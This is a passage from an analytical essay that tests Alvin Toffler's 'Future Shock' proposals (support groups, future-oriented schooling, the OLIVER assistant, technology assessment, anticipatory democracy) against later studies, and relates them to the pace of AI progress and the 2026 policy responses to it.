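Toffler's favourite social remedy came from Herbert Gerjuoy, a psychologist at the Human Resources Research Organization. Gerjuoy proposed temporary "situational groups" for people going through the same transition, such as a divorce, a new baby, a change of occupation or retirement. Toffler wrote that more than 100,000 Americans moved house on any given day, but hardly anyone thought of them as a group. Group members would meet once or for a few months, swap practical ideas and hear from people further along. Gerjuoy wanted them to plan for their new situation rather than go over the past.

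The large trials closest to Gerjuoy's idea are the Michigan JOBS studies. In the first, Robert Caplan and colleagues (1989) randomly assigned 928 people who had recently lost work to either a group programme or a booklet on job hunting. The groups met for eight three-hour sessions over two weeks to practise looking for work, support one another and rehearse what to do after a rejection. Over the next four months, group members who found work got better jobs than people who received the booklet, and those still unemployed remained more motivated to search. Amiram Vinokur, Richard Price and Yaacov Schul (1995) tested a shorter version with 1,801 people and found that it mainly benefited those at high risk of depression. These results support Gerjuoy's idea, particularly his emphasis on planning, but they do not show how much the company of other unemployed people added to the lessons in job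 hunting.

Toffler also wanted ordinary people to act as "crisis counselors". Someone who had recently divorced or moved to a new city would advise others doing the same, and computers would match them. Mary Vachon and colleagues (1980) tested a similar idea on a kind of loss that Toffler thought could be fatal. They studied 162 widows in Toronto and paired 68 of them with another widow for emotional and practical help. The paired women went through the same stages of adjustment as the others but reached them sooner, which is encouraging for Toffler's proposal.

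But talking does not always help. Suzanna Rose and colleagues (2002) reviewed trials of single-session debriefing, in which people describe a traumatic event soon after it happens. Debriefing did not prevent post-traumatic stress disorder, and in one trial the people who received it had a higher risk a year later. These findings make Gerjuoy's preference for plans over griping look sensible, although a trauma is very different from a house move.

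Toffler also proposed making changes more gradual. He borrowed the idea from halfway houses, where prisoners work in the community by day and return at night. Former nomads had settled in rings around Khartoum. The outermost families lived in tents, the next in mud-walled huts with tent roofs, and those nearest the city in mud huts with tin roofs. When the police set out to tear down the tents, the planner Constantinos Doxiadis recommended bringing services to the families instead, because he saw the rings as a way for them to learn city life in steps.

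Toffler thought that retirement, too, should happen in stages. Esteban Calvo, Kelly Haverstick and Steven Sass (2009) compared Americans who had retired gradually with those who had stopped at once. The retirees' happiness depended on whether they felt they had chosen to retire, and retiring gradually made little difference in itself. This finding fits poorly with a theory about the speed of change, because people forced out gradually may be no happier than those forced out at once.

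For people who could not keep up at all, Toffler wanted "enclaves of the past", slow communities modelled partly on Amish villages, with limited traffic, weekly newspapers and a few hours of television a day. People could stay for weeks or years at public expense. He also wanted to subsidise the enclaves so that someone would be left to "pick up the pieces" if, say, a new food additive poisoned everyone else. This second argument is sound whether or not future shock exists, because it depends only on the risk that a society will adopt something disastrous everywhere at once.

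### Schools for the future

Toffler wanted education to increase people's ability to handle change, which he called "cope-ability". He argued that bells, fixed rows of seats and a single teacher in charge had prepared children well for factory work, but would not prepare them for working in temporary teams and having several careers.

Toffler proposed a "Council of the Future" in every school and community, in which students, parents, teachers and specialists would imagine several possible futures and work out what pupils would need in each. A subject would stay compulsory only if its supporters could show that it would be useful in the future. Schools would replace the permanent curriculum with temporary ones and offer scores of optional subjects, including courses of two or three weeks that pupils could sample. Toffler admitted that this would make overchoice worse and might leave people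 with little in common. He therefore wanted every pupil to develop the same skills in learning, relating and choosing. Learning meant knowing how to test information and discard old ideas. Relating meant forming friendships quickly when people keep moving away, and choosing meant knowing one's own values well enough to decide between many options.

Later writers seem to have joined two sentences from this part of the book to make its best-known line, that the illiterate of the twenty-first century will be those who cannot "learn, unlearn and relearn". Posters and speeches credit the whole line to Toffler, but only the quoted words are his. They come from the sentence just before he quotes Gerjuoy, who said that tomorrow's illiterate would be "the man who has not learned how to learn".

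Many educational psychologists object that learning how to learn depends heavily on prior knowledge. Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie (1988) gave 64 American pupils an account of half an inning of baseball and asked them to re-enact it. Weak readers who knew a lot about baseball did better than strong readers who knew little. Toffler insisted he was not arguing against facts, but a pupil who samples a new subject every three weeks may never know enough about any of them to judge new information well.

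Choosing subjects for their future use also requires knowing which ones will be useful. Toffler doubted that every child needed algebra or French and suggested probability, logic and computer programming instead. He also wanted schools to take children, even from nursery school, out in submarines to prepare some of them for life under the sea. A school that followed all this advice in 1970 would have been right about programming but would have wasted a good deal of effort on undersea training. Toffler could answer that he wanted a variety of courses because no one can tell beforehand which will prove useless. But the useless courses still take up pupils' time, and a long-established subject such as algebra is useful in many different futures.

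Resilience training, which teaches people to keep functioning through disruption, is a fair modern test of whether schools can teach cope-ability. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites a review of 38 randomised trials with 15,730 children and adolescents. The pooled result from 21 of those trials was a small improvement of 0.17 standard deviations, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low certainty. Workplace programmes had an effect of 0.26 soon after training but only 0.07 at later follow-up. People can apparently learn some resilience, but these courses fall far short of the large increase in adaptability that Toffler hoped for.

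Toffler put even more weight on teaching pupils to look ahead. He wrote that a fast driver needs the exit sign placed further before the exit, and that people in a fast-changing society likewise need to see further into the future. But rapid change also makes the distant future harder to predict, which the comparison leaves out. Toffler therefore wanted pupils to consider several possible futures. They would take courses on the future, read science fiction and write "future autobiographies" about themselves five, ten or twenty years on. Pupils who wrote one at twelve would reread it at fifteen.

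To show how badly schools neglected the future, Toffler described an experiment by John Condry, a psychologist at Cornell. Condry gave students at Cornell and the University of California, Los Angeles, the opening of a story about a Professor Hoffman and his wife, whose adopted Korean daughter is found crying in torn clothes while other children stare. Half the students read it in the past tense and had to say what the Hoffmans did, while the other half read it in the future tense and had to say what the Hoffmans would do. The past-tense group wrote rich endings with new characters and dialogue, and the future-tense group wrote thin, forced ones.

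Toffler blamed the difference on an education that stops at the present. But people almost never tell stories in the future tense, so the students may have found it awkward. Condry's result would support Toffler better if students who had taken courses about the future wrote fuller endings than those who had not.

There is better evidence that thinking about the future can help pupils. Toffler cited the sociologist Benjamin Singer, who argued that children's pictures of the adults they hope to become give schoolwork its meaning. Daphna Oyserman, Deborah Bybee and Kathy Terry (2006) tested a programme based on a similar idea, "possible selves", with 264 eighth-graders from low-income families in Detroit. Pupils in the programme chose pictures of the adults they wanted to be, drew timelines with obstacles and forks in the road, and connected distant goals to what they could do that week. Over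 the next two years they had better grades, fewer absences and fewer symptoms of depression than the control group. The researchers expected a picture of the future to change behaviour only if pupils linked it to practical steps and treated difficulty as normal. Courses in forecasting or science fiction do not necessarily teach pupils to do either, and the trial did not test whether pupils coped better with rapid change.

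### OLIVER and the AI assistant

Toffler also presented OLIVER, a computerized personal assistant that computer researchers imagined in the 1960s, as a possible relief from decision overload. The name was short for On-Line Interactive Vicarious Expediter and Responder and referred to the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge. A simple OLIVER would keep track of which friends drank martinis, pay the rent and order flowers for a wife's birthday. A more advanced one would work out its owner's values from his words and choices, make larger decisions for him and even attend meetings in his place. Toffler asked, however, whether people wanted a world full of OLIVERs and who should have access to them.

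Recent studies suggest that AI assistants reduce people's workload when they take over a routine task. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 American doctors to use one of two AI tools that draft notes from conversations with patients, or to work as usual. One tool cut the time doctors spent on each note by about a tenth. Doctors using either tool reported a somewhat lower task load, although they knew which group they were in.

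Checking an AI assistant's work is a burden. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work. Most said it reduced their mental effort, but some of the remaining effort had shifted from doing the task to verifying the result. In a survey of 1,488 American workers, Julie Bedard and colleagues (2026) found more mental fatigue among those who had to supervise AI closely, and less burnout among those who used it to replace repetitive work. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and workers with demanding jobs may also have to supervise AI most.

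People may also put the effort they save into more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026) spent eight months studying a technology company with about 200 employees. Staff who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into their breaks and evenings, often without being asked. Toffler's account of acceleration would predict this, since a tool that speeds up each task leaves time for more tasks, each requiring its own decisions. However, the study covers only one company, and others may let their staff finish earlier instead.

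An owner could avoid the burden of checking OLIVER's advice by trusting it, but bad advice would then do more damage. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi describe an experiment in which doctors read chest X-rays less accurately after getting wrong advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. In another experiment, with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think harder about an AI system's recommendations before accepting them. The participants relied less on bad advice, but they liked these designs less than the ones that let them agree without much thought.

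## Whether institutions can keep up, from 1970 to AI

Toffler thought governments could suffer from future shock too. He meant that their decision-making breaks down when events move faster than officials can respond. He quoted the British social scientist Sir Geoffrey Vickers, who warned that change was speeding up while people's ability to respond was not, and that past some threshold they would lose control.

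This claim is about institutional delay, not human physiology, so the weak evidence on life events and stress hormones does not undermine it. If a problem changes every six months and a ministry takes two years to act on it, the ministry will be acting on a situation that no longer exists. Researchers could in principle measure both intervals, which makes collective future shock easier to test than the individual kind.

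Toffler mostly listed things that had gone wrong. The American urban renewal programme had spent more than three billion dollars and, according to an expert he quoted, reduced the supply of cheap housing. New York had been through a water shortage, a subway strike, a blackout and a teachers' walkout in a short time. Slow decisions may explain some of these failures, but faster decisions would not fix a programme that demolishes more cheap homes than it builds.

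Toffler blamed "technocratic planning", meaning planning by experts and officials in capitalist and communist countries alike. In his view, the planners cared almost entirely about economic gain. They seldom looked more than a few years ahead, so they would build a power plant without asking whether it would put people out of work a decade later. They also gave orders from the top, far from the people who could see what was happening. Top-down control is the fault most closely tied to the speed of change, since a narrow focus on economics would do harm in a slow-changing society too. A report that has to pass up a hierarchy before anyone can act on it may be out of date when it arrives.

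### Ranking institutions by speed

In *Revolutionary Wealth* (2006), Alvin and Heidi Toffler compared American institutions to cars travelling at different speeds. According to a column on the Virginia policy website Bacon's Rebellion, they put the fastest companies at 100 miles an hour, civil society groups at 90, the family at 60 and labour unions at 30. Government bureaucracies and regulators were at 20, schools at 10, intergovernmental organisations at 5, political institutions at 3 and the law at 1.

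These speeds look like illustrations, not measurements. The column mentions no method, and when Toffler repeated the comparison in an interview, ThinkAdvisor's *Who* (2008), he put the public sector as a whole at 15 miles an hour at most. Nobody has defined what a mile represents for a family or a court, so the numbers add nothing to the order. The order itself is plausible, since a legislature usually takes longer to change than a company.

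Toffler called the mismatch "desynchronization" and did not want to remove all of it. In a 2006 strategy+business interview titled *Alvin Toffler*, he said that speeding up one operation always leaves another behind, and that some mismatch keeps competition and innovation going but too much could throw whole economies into chaos. He did not say how much is too much, just as he never said where the adaptive range ends.

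The ranking is also closer to Ogburn's cultural lag than to future shock, because the problem is the gap in speed between institutions. People sign thirty-year mortgages partly because they expect property law to stay much the same, though the ranking makes such slowness look like a defect. In Toffler's own terms, the law can be a stability zone.

### Screening new technology

Toffler did not want a moratorium on change. He thought that turning away from technology would be "not only stupid but immoral" while most of the world was poor. He wrote that the issue was "not discovery but diffusion", and he wanted scientists to remain free to investigate what they liked while society regulated how their inventions spread.

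Toffler wanted people to ask four questions about any major technology before it spread. How will it affect the natural environment, including in distant places and years later, as DDT did? How will it change society, as the car reshaped cities? What will it do to people's values? Will it speed up other changes, or help people control them? He proposed a new profession of "value impact forecasters" to work on the third question.

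Only the question about speed comes from the theory of future shock, and it is the hardest to use. The computer would have rated poorly on it in 1970, since computers speed up almost any work people give them. Yet Toffler counted on computers to match people with crisis counselors and to tabulate votes in public assemblies. A technology with many uses often increases both the pace of change and people's control over that change, and Toffler gave no way to weigh one against the other.

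Toffler proposed practical ways to regulate new technology. Companies would employ staff to study the consequences of their products. They might have to try an innovation in a limited area and publish a report on its effects before selling it everywhere. They might also pay premiums into an insurance pool that would cover later damage. A public agency called a "technology ombudsman" would investigate complaints and could sue. For the innovations with the largest effects, an appraisal agency could ask a court to impose a delay until the public had discussed them fully. Toffler preferred self-regulation where it worked, but he thought it often failed.

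Toffler also suggested a rule that nobody should make a change to nature that is too big and sudden to monitor and correct. Egypt's Aswan Dam might slowly make farmland salty, but people could watch for the salt and act. A scheme to flood the interior of Brazil would not give them that chance. This is probably his best proposal, because regulators can apply it without predicting the harm, as long as they can judge whether they would notice it in time to undo it.

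The rest of the screen depends much more on prediction. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Limited trials help with a side effect that appears in each user, such as a rash from a cosmetic. They help much less with effects that depend on how many people use the technology. A trial of the car in one small town would have revealed some accidents and noise, but not the growth of suburbs that followed when car ownership became common.

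### The Office of Technology Assessment

The United States tried part of this. Toffler had mentioned a proposal by Congressman Emilio Daddario for a federal technology assessment board. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it, and Daddario became the first director. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, oversaw its work. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. In 1983, for example, it found little scientific support for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

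The OTA could not delay a product, sue a company or demand an impact report, so its history tests only the mildest part of Toffler's plan. It shows that a public body can assess technology competently and keep the respect of both parties for a long time. Congress had created the office to help it keep up with technology, but a full study often took a year or two, and critics complained that some arrived after Congress needed them.

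In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year, as part of its spending cuts. The Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, admired Toffler and wrote the foreword to the Tofflers' *Creating a New Civilization*, but this evidently did not commit him to the kind of institution Toffler favored. The closure fits Toffler's complaint about short horizons, since legislators could count the savings that year, while the harm from losing the office's advice would appear slowly and be hard to trace.

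### Anticipatory democracy

Toffler wanted citizens to help choose their society's goals rather than leave the choice to experts, even experts with better forecasts. He proposed "social future assemblies" in every city and neighbourhood, where people would serve for a few days or weeks, as they do on juries. They would discuss what kind of world they wanted in ten, twenty or thirty years, and technical staff would explain the costs of different choices. The assemblies would advise elected representatives but not bind them. He called this anticipatory democracy and wanted each rich country to spend five years on a first round.

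Others would take part from home. Toffler described a 1969 televised game in which teams played the governments of the United States, Russia and China during an imaginary war in the Congo. About 50,000 high school students in Boston, Philadelphia and Syracuse watched and phoned in advice. He imagined versions with millions of players.

His main argument for all this was practical. Planners in a complex society need fast and honest feedback, and people who had no part in setting a goal can obstruct it. That is sensible, but consulting millions of people takes time, and he had complained of slow decisions. He could answer that a government that has already settled its long-range goals will decide faster when something happens. This would be true only if the goals were specific enough to favour one decision over another, and large assemblies tend to agree on vague goals.

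Washington state ran one of the largest experiments of this kind. In 1974 Governor Daniel Evans launched Alternatives for Washington, which drew tens of thousands of residents into meetings, surveys and discussion of televised programmes about the state's future. Participants compared several possible futures and said which they preferred. The turnout showed that people were willing to take part, which many of Toffler's critics would have doubted. But legislators had no duty to act on the results, and the project, though meant to look decades ahead, depended on Evans and ended not long after he left office in 1977.

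### The pace of AI

Artificial intelligence is developing much faster than any of the examples Toffler had. The researchers discussed here are not testing his theory, so the comparisons with it are interpretations.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

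This allows a rough version of Vickers's comparison. If the trend holds while a government spends *m* months on a decision, the time horizon grows by a factor of

2^(*m*/3.6)

Over the two years a law might take, that is a change of about a hundredfold. The European Union's AI Act took more than three. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained little about general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and negotiators had to add rules for such models before the law came into force in August 2024. A government in full collective future shock could not have adapted the law while writing it, as they did, but they were catching up with a product that millions of people already used.

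METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

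Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measures what a model can do, not how much anyone's life has changed. The 1971 note on *Future Shock* drew the same distinction about technology in general.

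The same article mentions a METR study from earlier in November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the developer Anthropic. AI that speeds up AI research is a much better example of Toffler's "accelerative thrust" than the electric frying pan, which was one of his own examples.

### Whether slow adoption gives institutions time

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how regulators, legislatures and courts might not keep pace with faster AI progress, and how political elites might gain a temporary advantage and use it to capture institutions. Faster change may also raise the cost of moving workers between jobs, as some economists think it did in the "China shock", when imports from China displaced many American factory workers.

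This last point supports Toffler's belief that speed itself does harm, and it doesn't depend on a theory of stress. If an industry sheds half its jobs over thirty years, much of the loss can come from workers retiring. If it sheds the same number in three years, it has to dismiss most of the workers in those jobs, and they all look for work at once.

Research can also fall behind. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (2026), a paper on education reform, notes that earlier classroom tools such as clickers, the handsets pupils use to answer questions, stayed much the same while teachers learned to use them. AI tools gain new abilities within months, so findings about a particular tool may be out of date by publication. A school that waits for good evidence may therefore wait indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends making governments more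 responsive and technically literate beforehand, because the time to prepare may be short.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time than this. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains their three stages. Creating a language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion is usually slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work.

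Toffler made almost the same distinction between discovery and diffusion. He wanted governments to slow diffusion down, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it is already slow and gives institutions many chances to intervene. Which of them is right about AI depends on what counts as adoption. A survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, and that it had spread faster than the personal computer. But they estimated that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the estimate of working hours is probably well out of date, though there is still a gap between trying a tool and reorganising work around it.

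AI may also avoid some of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity. A company can replace the model behind an existing service overnight without its customers having to rebuild anything. Misuse does not require wide adoption, since one person with a capable model may be enough for a serious cyberattack. A laboratory can also use a model to build the next one before releasing either. That counts as discovery, so neither Toffler's screen nor a policy aimed at deployment would cover it.

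Narayanan and Kapoor answer the last point by arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A better model still needs a hospital's permission to treat patients. They accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising. Newsroom America reports that when METR published its new results, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review it was no surprise that models fell short on open-ended tasks, which suggests no change of mind so far. Their view should change if there is a sharp fall in the time between when a model can first do a job and when hospitals, courts and ministries routinely rely on it. METR's charts do not measure that interval.

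### Measuring a society's capacity

Toffler wanted governments to measure social change as carefully as they measure the economy. He proposed a "transience index" for how often people make and break their ties, and similar measures of novelty and choice. He needed these measurements to support his 1970 diagnosis, but he called for them only after making it.

Researchers on AI risk have begun to study a related problem. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether those responses work. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose the country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what it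 can do straight after a shock, for instance with emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They tried the framework on Australia, looking at cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They found specific weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity. But they gave no overall score, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough, and many of their sources only ranked countries against one another. The framework also describes a country at one moment, so it cannot yet show whether its capacity is growing as fast as the risks.

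For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, a report from Elon University in North Carolina, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 technology experts to answer questions between December 2025 and February 2026. Of the 386 who replied, 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger part in people's lives within ten years. Forty-five per cent said people would be only a little resilient or not at all resilient to that much change, and about half said people would be somewhat to very resilient.

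The sample was not random, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so the percentages describe the respondents, not experts in general. The written answers are more useful. Many called for an "institutions-first" approach because they thought individual grit would not be enough, and Toffler went beyond personal tactics for the same reason. They suggested safety audits before deployment, local citizen assemblies and "analog communities", and his book contains close equivalents of all three. Many also expected most people to accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient. This danger differs from future shock because people who feel no strain have no reason to slow down.

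### Two quick responses

Some institutions have responded quickly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules between one annual conference and the next. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions appear publicly under their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

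A conference can do this because a small committee sets the rules for one year and can drop them the next, so a mistake does little harm. A legislature that changes criminal law or pensions has good reason to take longer. The conference is still under pressure despite acting quickly. Its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, against about 800 for each of the two previous editions. The videos may help reviewers find authors who understand their own results, but someone still has to watch them.

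The United States government has also moved within months towards something that partly resembles Toffler's screen. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. At METR's rate, 30 days is about a quarter of the doubling time, so a review of that length could keep up where a two-year study could not. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

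Like Toffler's plan, the framework applies before a product spreads and leaves research alone. The two differ mostly in who gets to know and decide. Toffler wanted companies to publish their findings and an agency to seek a delay in court so that the public could debate the technology. In June the executive branch imposed the delay itself, and in early November it was still keeping the framework's details secret, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials ask any of Toffler's four questions, and the public has no more say over the pace of AI than before.
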